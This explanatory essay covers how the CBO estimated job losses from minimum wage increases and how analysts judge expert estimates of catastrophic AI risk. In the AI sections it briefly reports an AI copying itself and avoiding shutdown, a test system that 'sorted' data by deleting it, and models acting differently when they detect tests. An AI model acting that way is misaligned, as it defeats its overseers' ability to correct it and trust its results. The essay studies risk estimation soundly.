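CBO (2019) explained its method in an appendix to a report on raising the federal minimum wage to as much as $15 an hour. The analysts started with 11 studies of all or most of the workers whose pay a minimum wage directly raises. They looked for the estimate each research team preferred, and in several cases asked the team which one that was. CBO later explained that it used a paper on Seattle's increase that covered potential new workers as well as existing ones, but couldn't use a second Seattle paper, which followed only people who already had jobs and so would have missed a fall in hiring.

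The next step was to convert every estimate to an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in affected workers' employment for each 1 per cent rise in their pay. Much of the older research measures how a higher legal minimum changes employment among all teenagers. Past increases directly affected only about a quarter of employed teenagers, whose pay rose by about 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the minimum. Correcting for both multiplies the elasticity by about 6.5, so −0.07 for all teenagers becomes −0.46 for those the law affects.

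In this common unit, the 11 estimates are:

+0.4, +0.3, +0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.9, −1.0, −1.2, −1.7, −1.7

If affected workers' pay rises by 10 per cent, the first study implies 4 per cent more jobs for them and the last implies 17 per cent fewer. The median is −0.2, but because no study falls between −0.2 and −0.9, dropping the middle study would move it to −0.55.

CBO examined this weakness by resampling, which means drawing new lists of studies at random from the original list and checking how much the answer changes. In the simplest version, an analyst draws 11 studies, returning each to the pool before drawing the next. Nearly two in five of the resulting lists have a median of −0.9 or lower.

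That was a reason to expect larger job losses than −0.2 implies. CBO also had reasons to expect smaller ones. Publication bias may have exaggerated the losses, and several of the 11 studies examined unusually large increases. CBO also thought that adults were probably no more sensitive than teenagers, whom economists have studied far more. It settled on a median of −0.25 and this distribution:

| Own-wage elasticity | Approximate chance |
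|---|---|
| Above zero (more jobs) | 1 in 6 |
| 0 to −0.25 | 1 in 3 |
| −0.25 to −0.75 | 1 in 3 |
| Below −0.75 | 1 in 6 |

Judgement plays a large part in this result. The plain average of the 11 estimates is −0.55, while the mean of CBO's distribution is −0.29. The agency considered but rejected a conventional meta-analysis, which gives more weight to studies with smaller margins of error. CBO judged that most of the uncertainty comes from how researchers designed their studies and whether the findings apply elsewhere, and a small margin of error doesn't resolve either problem.

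The distribution covers the first year. CBO also used seven of the studies to compare effects after three or more years with short-run effects. The ratios of longer-run to short-run effects ranged from 1 to 2, with a median of 1.5. Multiplying the short-run elasticity of −0.25 by 1.5 gives a long-run elasticity of about −0.38.

### The estimate for a $15 minimum

To apply the elasticity to a bill, CBO projects what every worker would earn without the bill. For each affected worker, it multiplies the required percentage pay rise by the elasticity to get the probability of being out of work, then adds up those probabilities. It uses a larger elasticity if the bill covers more workers, raises their pay more, gives employers longer to adjust or indexes the minimum to wages or prices.

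The analysts repeat the calculation 1,000 times with randomly drawn values for wage growth and the elasticity. The middle two-thirds of the results form the likely range. CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income*, the 2019 report itself, gives these results for 2025:

| Minimum wage by 2025 | Workers directly affected | Median change in jobs | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 17 million | −1.3 million | About zero to −3.7 million |
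| $12 | 5 million | −0.3 million | About zero to −0.8 million |
| $10 | 1.5 million | About zero | About zero to −0.1 million |

A legislator's staff can roughly check the first row. The $15 option would raise the pay of the 17 million workers by an average of 21 per cent, and 17 million × 0.21 × 0.38 is about 1.36 million.

There is a one-third chance that the true figure lies outside the likely range, so the high end is not a worst case. Although the range is wide, legislators can still use it to compare options. Even the high end for a $12 minimum is a smaller job loss than the central estimate for $15. A legislator who wants to avoid losing more than a million jobs can choose between the two without knowing which economists are right.

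### Why the mean and the median differ

The true figure is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean also depends on how far away the other possibilities are. Suppose job losses of zero, 200,000, 500,000, 900,000 and 1.9 million are equally likely. The median loss is 500,000 and the mean is 700,000. If the largest loss were 2.9 million, the mean would rise to 900,000 but the median would stay the same.

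CBO's distribution is lopsided because the elasticity could be much more negative than −0.25 but is unlikely to be far above it. Wage growth adds to the imbalance. If pay would rise fast enough without the law, the new minimum would affect nobody, and job losses can't fall below zero. The more slowly pay rises, the more workers the minimum affects and the more jobs are lost.

CBO's 2019 report led with the median, but its online calculator and more recent report lead with the mean, because the mean matters more for the budget. Even a small chance of very large job losses raises the expected cost of unemployment benefits. Both figures are valid, but a legislator who compares one bill's median with another bill's mean will misjudge them.

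### How the estimate has moved since 2014

CBO's median elasticity was −0.16 in its first report, in 2014, and −0.25 in 2019. The agency attributed the increase to its reading of the research, including the five studies with elasticities from −0.9 to −1.7. For the $15 option, CBO used the long-run figure of −0.38, because the 2019 report measured job losses five years after the first step of the minimum wage increase, rather than two years as in 2014. It called the longer period the primary reason for the larger elasticity, but by these numbers the new reading of the research mattered about as much, since each change made the elasticity roughly 50 percent larger.

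CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) cut the median to −0.2 after several new studies found smaller effects. The estimate for teenagers did not change, so the whole reduction came from the adult estimate, where the median elasticity halved from −0.148 to −0.073. For a $17 minimum by 2029, CBO projected a mean loss of 700,000 jobs and a median loss of 500,000. It estimated a one-third chance of a loss between zero and 500,000 jobs, and another one-third chance of a loss between 500,000 and 1.4 million.

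This estimate isn't directly comparable with the larger job losses the 2019 report projected for $15, because wages and many state minimums had risen in the meantime. The 2023 bill would therefore directly affect only 8.9 million workers, about half as many as the $15 option. CBO last updated its online calculator, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, in January 2024, and seems to have published no newer minimum wage estimate.

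### When the dispute matters

Whether a legislator needs to know the exact elasticity depends on what the law is for. If a minimum wage raises the pay of 10 million workers by 10 per cent and the elasticity is −0.25, employment among them falls by 2.5 per cent, or 250,000 jobs. The remaining 97.5 per cent earn 10 per cent more, so the group's total earnings rise by 7.25 per cent (0.975 × 1.10 = 1.0725).

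| Elasticity | Change in jobs | Change in total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +400,000 | +14.4% |
| 0 | 0 | +10% |
| −0.25 | −250,000 | +7.25% |
| −0.75 | −750,000 | +1.75% |
| −0.91 | −910,000 | About zero |
| −1.7 | −1,700,000 | −8.7% |

With a 10 per cent pay rise, total earnings fall only if the elasticity is below about −0.91. This break-even elasticity is −1 ÷ (1 + w), where w is the pay rise written as a decimal. It is closer to zero for larger rises, so a weaker employment response is enough to reduce total earnings. Four of CBO's 11 studies have elasticities below the break-even point for a 10 per cent rise, but CBO's distribution puts the chance of such values in the first year at less than one in six.

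Legislators who mainly want to raise the total pay of low-wage workers can therefore support this increase without settling the dispute over short-run job losses. Those who mainly want to protect jobs need to settle that dispute first, because the same range runs from no jobs lost to 750,000.

Two complications weaken the first legislator's case. If the long-run multiplier of 1.5 applies across the distribution, an elasticity of −0.75 becomes about −1.13, and total earnings fall by 2.4 per cent. Some groups can also lose even if the average effect is a gain. For the $15 option in 2019, CBO projected a pay rise of 28 per cent for affected teenagers and a median elasticity of −0.83, which imply a fall of nearly 2 per cent in their total earnings. For affected adults, the pay rise was 19 per cent and the elasticity −0.27, which imply a gain of about 13 per cent.

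CBO also estimated that the $15 option would lift a net 1.3 million people out of poverty but reduce the total income of all American families by $9 billion, or 0.1 per cent. Most of the losses would fall on families well above the poverty line. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same median estimate, depending on whether they care more about poverty or national income.

### Objections to the weights

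Ben Zipperer quickly objected to the 2019 estimate. He had co-written the study of 138 minimum wage increases that supplied the +0.4 on CBO's list. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds*, he calculated that CBO's 2014 assumptions would have produced a loss of about 700,000 jobs instead of 1.3 million. (This left-leaning institute is separate from the pro-business Employment Policies Institute.) He argued that the best new research pointed to smaller losses, and that other studies on the list covered only a few increases or narrow groups of workers. He added that even by CBO's figures, low-wage workers as a whole would earn $44 billion more a year.

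CBO's 2023 revision moved in his direction. But critics on the other side can also draw on the list of 11, since removing a single study with an elasticity of −0.2 more than doubles the median. In Zipperer's calculation, CBO's 2014 and 2019 assumptions give job losses that differ by 600,000 for the same bill, which is a good reason to quote the range and not just the headline estimate.

Headlines often leave out the range. Mashayekhi (2021) reported CBO's estimate for a later $15 bill in the Fortune article *$15 minimum wage would cost 1.4 million jobs*. The headline also mentioned that the bill could lift 900,000 people out of poverty, but it gave no range for either number. It also left out the projection in CBO's *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021* (2021) that affected workers' pay would rise by a net $333 billion over the decade.

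Politicians and campaigners also pick the figures that suit them. After the 2023 report, the Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats' statement *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023) stressed that up to 19 million workers would get a raise. The Daily Signal's *4 Ways Struggling Americans Would Bear Brutal Impact of $17 Minimum Wage* led with the 700,000 lost jobs from the same CBO analysis.

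### Manski's case for bounds

The economist Charles Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, argues that policy analysts routinely make exact predictions from assumptions they can't support. His main example is CBO's "scores", its estimates of what bills would do to the federal budget. In March 2010 CBO told the Speaker of the House, without giving a margin of error, that the pending health care bill would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, replied that it would increase them by $562 billion, also without a margin of error.

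Manski calls such a pair "dueling certitudes". Each figure may follow logically from its own assumptions, but the public isn't told which assumptions produced the gap. The two Pennsylvania job forecasts fit the description. Manski blames incentives, because journals reward strong findings and politicians want simple answers. He repeats a story, which he says may be apocryphal, that President Lyndon Johnson rejected an economist's range and asked for a single number.

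Manski would have analysts report bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and with assumptions that most people find believable. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, illustrates the idea with missing data. Suppose that researchers survey a group of workers a year after a minimum wage increase. Eighty per cent reply, and 90 per cent of those have jobs. Nobody knows about the rest, who might all be out of work or all be employed:

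lowest possible employment rate = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 72%

highest possible employment rate = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 92%

Surveying ten times as many people would not narrow the gap if a fifth of them still failed to reply. An analyst could report exactly 90 per cent by assuming that the workers who did not reply resemble those who did, but people who have lost their jobs may be harder to reach. Manski calls this trade-off the "law of decreasing credibility", because stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe.

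These bounds differ from CBO's likely range, which is a judgement about probability. If CBO did not judge between its 11 studies, it could say only that the elasticity might be anywhere from +0.4 to −1.7. In the example of 10 million workers, that means anything from 400,000 more jobs to 1.7 million fewer. CBO considers both extremes very unlikely, and a legislator would probably want to know that. But a legislator who uses the narrower range has to trust CBO's judgement, and the wider range shows how much that judgement narrows the estimate.

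Analysts can report what the data show under each set of assumptions. Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin studied whether confining young offenders in Utah made them more likely to reoffend than treating them outside an institution. Without assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. The results suggested that confinement increased reoffending if judges chose whichever sentence would minimise it, but reduced reoffending if judges confined only the higher-risk offenders. Legislators could then see that they needed to find out how judges chose. For the minimum wage, a similar report would show how the estimate changes with the choice of comparison states.

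Manski's criticism applies more to CBO's budget scores than to its work on the minimum wage, where it has published ranges for the effect on jobs since at least 2019. The criticism applies fully to some people who use CBO's research. According to The Daily Signal's *Democrats’ Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable*, the Employment Policies Institute used a model based partly on that research to predict that a $25 federal minimum would eliminate 5.01 million jobs, though CBO's own work can't support a figure that precise even for a $15 minimum.

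### Why a budget needs one number

CBO (2025) explains that its cost estimates give a specific amount because lawmakers use them to enforce budget rules as well as to inform debate. Lawmakers couldn't tell whether a bill broke a rule against adding to the deficit if its estimate ran from a saving of $138 billion to a cost of $562 billion.

Elmendorf, then CBO's director, said in *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (2014) that the agency aimed for the middle of the distribution of possible outcomes. He also saw important limits on its ability to measure uncertainty and to help legislators use the results. Holtz-Eakin told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive ranges. Other sceptics point out that legislators bargain with one another, and that better information does not always improve the outcome of bargaining.

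Manski proposes publishing a low and a high score, and agreeing on a convention for choosing the point between them that the budget rules will use. Manski (2014) repeated the proposal at the event where Elmendorf spoke, warning that people may stop accepting CBO's scores if the agency keeps hiding its uncertainty. He had earlier cited Britain, where government departments had to give Parliament a central estimate of a bill's costs and benefits, with upper and lower bounds.

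The 2023 minimum wage report already gives a range for jobs. For the budget, it gives one figure, a $46 billion increase in deficits over ten years, and describes the uncertainty only in words. Congress needs one number when it applies a budget rule, but members deciding whether the policy is worth its risks can use the whole range. Congress would have to decide whether to use the mean or the median before it saw the scores. Otherwise each side could argue for whichever helped its bill.

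### What the method needs

CBO can build its distribution because economists have studied many minimum wage increases and can express the results in one unit. The studies must also have different weaknesses. If they all shared the same error, every resampled list would contain it, and the range would be narrow and wrong.

The new policy must also resemble the policies already studied. The $15 option only partly met this condition in 2019, because it would have roughly doubled the federal minimum and required larger pay rises than any recent federal increase or any state or local law that economists had studied. CBO made the elasticity about 20 per cent larger to allow for this. By 2023 it described the evidence on large increases as mixed, with some studies finding greater job losses than it projected and others finding none.

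A legislature considering an entirely new kind of policy or danger has no such list of results to resample. Analysts studying catastrophic risk from frontier AI often collect experts' opinions instead.

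## Judging estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

The four main kinds of evidence about AI catastrophe are surveys of AI researchers, tournaments in which forecasters argue over their estimates, models of how a particular disaster might unfold, and tests of what AI systems can do. None of these is a record of how often such catastrophes happen. People in the field often sum up their opinion in one number, "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others use the word more broadly.

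### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some very high answers raised the mean. The question set no deadline, and people could survive some forms of disempowerment.

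*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. An advocate could cite this survey to say that up to half of AI researchers see a risk of one in ten or more, and an opponent could cite it to say that the typical researcher sees a risk of one in twenty.

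The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a nearly identical question put to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Some researchers at AI companies have given even higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they don't share a time frame and Williams's depends on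 what governments do.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. The more expensive models gave higher figures. But language models learn from human writing, which includes this debate, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

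In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. They explained their estimates to one another over several months and could earn money by persuading others.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent. The AI experts' own estimates varied more than that, with the middle half ranging from 0.25 to 12 per cent, a factor of 48. A legislator who knows only the experts' median therefore knows very little about what another expert would estimate.

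Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

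This does not settle whom to trust about extinction, because the experts did no better over all 38 questions. The institute also found no correlation between a forecaster's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

### Why the two camps stay apart

The 250-fold gap that Lohn cites comes from a follow-up project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 and reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, choosing people who strongly disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement referred the concerned experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

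The question also covered a collapse short of extinction, in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, leaving the concerned group's median about 170 times as high. Some of this movement was unrelated to the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

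Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of their examples shows the arithmetic. A concerned forecaster starts at 25 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring development. If it happened she would drop to 6.2 per cent, and if it didn't she would rise to 29.7 per cent:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

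A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. If it has two possible answers, the estimates she would hold after each, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average to her present estimate, since otherwise she should already have changed it. A good crux is one where those two estimates are far apart.

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' own estimates, the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics' main cruxes concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems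 seeking power, while the concerned group looked to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The two groups disagreed much less over longer periods. Both thought there was around a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes, including the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much time people will have to respond.

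Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers another explanation. His survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others expect advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with such arguments.

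The evidence for this is weak. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Worry may lead people to read the research, rather than the research leading them to worry. The sceptics in the 2023 project had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side's case well, yet they barely changed their minds.

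Field's survey is more useful as a warning about labelling experts. Seventy-seven per cent of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

### What moved in 2025 and 2026

Experts now expect powerful AI sooner than they used to, and they expect it to matter more. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, where level 8 is a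 technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 since the same question was asked nine months earlier, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

AI progress soon made some of the experts' forecasts look too low. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

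It is harder to tell whether estimates of catastrophe have changed, because nobody has asked the same people the same question over the whole period. The most comparable estimates are for an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert on the panel puts the chance of such a disaster at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the estimates are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. In 2022, tournament forecasters put the 2030 risk at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. These estimates are poor evidence of a trend because the ranges overlap and come from different people.

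The panel thought much smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave the higher probability here, so their low figures for extinction do not come from a general belief that AI is safe. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold much closer to this one than to extinction.

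In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

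These figures are much higher than the tournament's mainly because "catastrophic" had a broader meaning. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so an expert who added up smaller losses over five years could reach the financial threshold without imagining one large disaster.

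Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake, because the total depends on how they are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent, if they were independent, but 10 per cent if the same underlying event caused them all. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks were related, and they warn readers against calculating a combined figure.

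| Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2023 follow-up, at the end | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
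| Expert panel, mid-2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such probabilities of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

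The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Statisticians call those cases a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters can also use a theory to estimate the risk of an event that nobody has seen. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often a large one should happen. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.

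That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust if it had proved reliable before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. She errs only on events with a true probability under 1 per cent, and each error barely worsens her score, so random variation in her other scores hides the difference. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably who was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

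This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it compares total scores on two different sets of questions, most of which concern events that are not rare. Testing a forecaster on rare events alone takes far fewer questions. Suppose she gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If she were right, about three of them would happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 per cent. Seeing none would therefore be fairly good evidence that she exaggerates. The real obstacle is that nobody can assemble 300 settled questions that resemble losing control of an advanced AI, so the argument about track records depends on the one about reference classes.

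Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule also sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. However, the tournament forecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, whom Narayanan and Kapoor would trust more than AI experts if they had to choose, underestimated it more than the experts did.

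Their own advice has a similar problem. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they promise to defend this in a later essay. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know whether a restriction would raise it.

### Tokson's reply

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that although extinction by AI has no precedent, each step towards it does. A forecaster can estimate the chance that people build AI more capable than themselves, the chance that it then pursues goals they did not intend, and the chance that this ends in extinction, then multiply the three to get the overall risk. As precedents, Tokson cites the many tasks at which machines already beat people for the first step; systems that misbehaved in tests, such as one that learned to "sort" data by deleting it, for the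 second; and the animal species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out for the third.

Engineers estimate the probability of a disaster by breaking it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this method to a 1975 study of major accidents at American nuclear reactors. They say it works where engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do yet for general-purpose AI.

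The 2023 project shows where Tokson's multiplication becomes difficult. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 per cent. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing their overall estimates by that first step gives a rough figure for everything that follows:

concerned: 25% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 28%

sceptics: 0.10% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.11%

Nearly all the disagreement is about the later steps, and the last step has the weakest precedents. The extinction of other species shows that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one, but not how likely an AI would be to destroy its builders, who might notice the danger in time.

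Multiplying probabilities also increases relative uncertainty. If the probability of each of three steps could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, the product could be from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent.

Tokson also relies on a claim that a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or more. In the 2023 survey, that was true for at most some wordings of the question. His precedents are good reasons not to treat the risk as zero, but a legislator cannot use them to judge whether 0.1 per cent or 25 per cent is nearer the truth.

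### Weighting the experts

Analysts in other fields sometimes give more weight to experts who know the limits of their own knowledge. They ask each expert for ranges that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten, and include some questions whose answers they already know. If one expert's ranges contain the right answer to 18 of 20 such questions and another's to only 10, the analysts give the first expert more weight on the remaining questions.

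Jackson and colleagues report that structured expert judgement has a long history in areas from nuclear safety to terrorism, though it takes time, money and a skilled facilitator. They also warn that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. The tournament results give little basis for weighting experts' estimates of the risk of AI extinction, because accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to views on long-term risk. An analyst who weighted only by the questions on AI progress would favour the more worried experts, but would be relying on just four outcomes that all reflect the same surprise.

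The method of averaging may matter more than the weights. The simple average of 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent is about 12.6 per cent, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.6 per cent. An analyst who reports a single "expert consensus" figure has therefore chosen between methods whose results can differ eight-fold, and readers may never be told about that choice.

### Scenarios, losses and capability tests

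Other researchers start with specific disasters instead of the overall risk. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two groups would repeat the exercise, learning from each other's work but judging independently. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to uncover dangers nobody had imagined, and to calm some exaggerated fears by showing that a story needs too many unlikely steps.

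Their simplest model comes from insurance. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from however many disasters occur:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the random number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a type of disaster happened once every 50 years on average and cost $100 billion each time, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, even though about 98 years in 100 would have no loss. The basic version of the model assumes a constant rate, which is a poor description of a fast-changing technology, so an extended version covers risks that change over time.

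Their precedent is terrorism insurance. The federal programme has asked American insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, in a specified wind. But the request they quote is about the bomb's cost, not its likelihood. Underwriters have much more practice at estimating cost, and the dispute over AI is mostly about likelihood.

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar approach to cyberattacks, for which more data exist. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, succeed 1 per cent of the time and do $200 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If AI raised the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 2 per cent, the expected damage would rise by $400 million to $600 million. In the real models, analysts take the starting figures from past attacks where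 they can, and experts estimate how much a given score on a test of AI hacking skill would change each figure.

A capability test can show that a model is able to find a flaw in a hospital's software, but not whether anyone will use it to do so or whether the hospital will notice in time. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat capabilities as a source of risk rather than a measure of it. Tests have other weaknesses. Models reach the maximum score on older ones, and some may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

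Modellers also tend to assume that the quantities in a model are independent. An attack with two steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 1 per cent chance overall if the steps are independent. If the same skill decides both steps, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked, and researchers have not agreed on how to represent these links.

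These models are useful to legislators because people can dispute a particular step. A critic who thinks 150 attempts is too many can change the number and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with a bare "10 per cent".

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes a different remedy, which is to report how much evidence lies behind an estimate. He writes the three shares from his die example, the evidence for (C), the evidence against (N) and the unknown (I), as [C, N, I]. The usual probability, C ÷ (C + N), leaves out the unknown share, so he adds two figures:

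Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, and Plausibility how far the evidence fails to rule it out. His two experts who both say "25 per cent" differ enormously on these measures:

| Expert's view | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.001 | 0.997 |

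The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the catastrophe is a matter of chance. More research would waste money, and legislators would have to reduce the risk or accept it. The second has almost no evidence either way. Research could change her estimate completely, and until then she can't rule out a catastrophe.

The same arithmetic could explain part of the 250-fold gap. A sceptic at [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and a concerned expert at [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] puts it at 25 per cent. They have equal Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the reassuring evidence. Lohn doesn't say that the real groups think this way, and nobody asked them. Their arguments suggest that they disagree about the evidence for catastrophe as well as the evidence against it.

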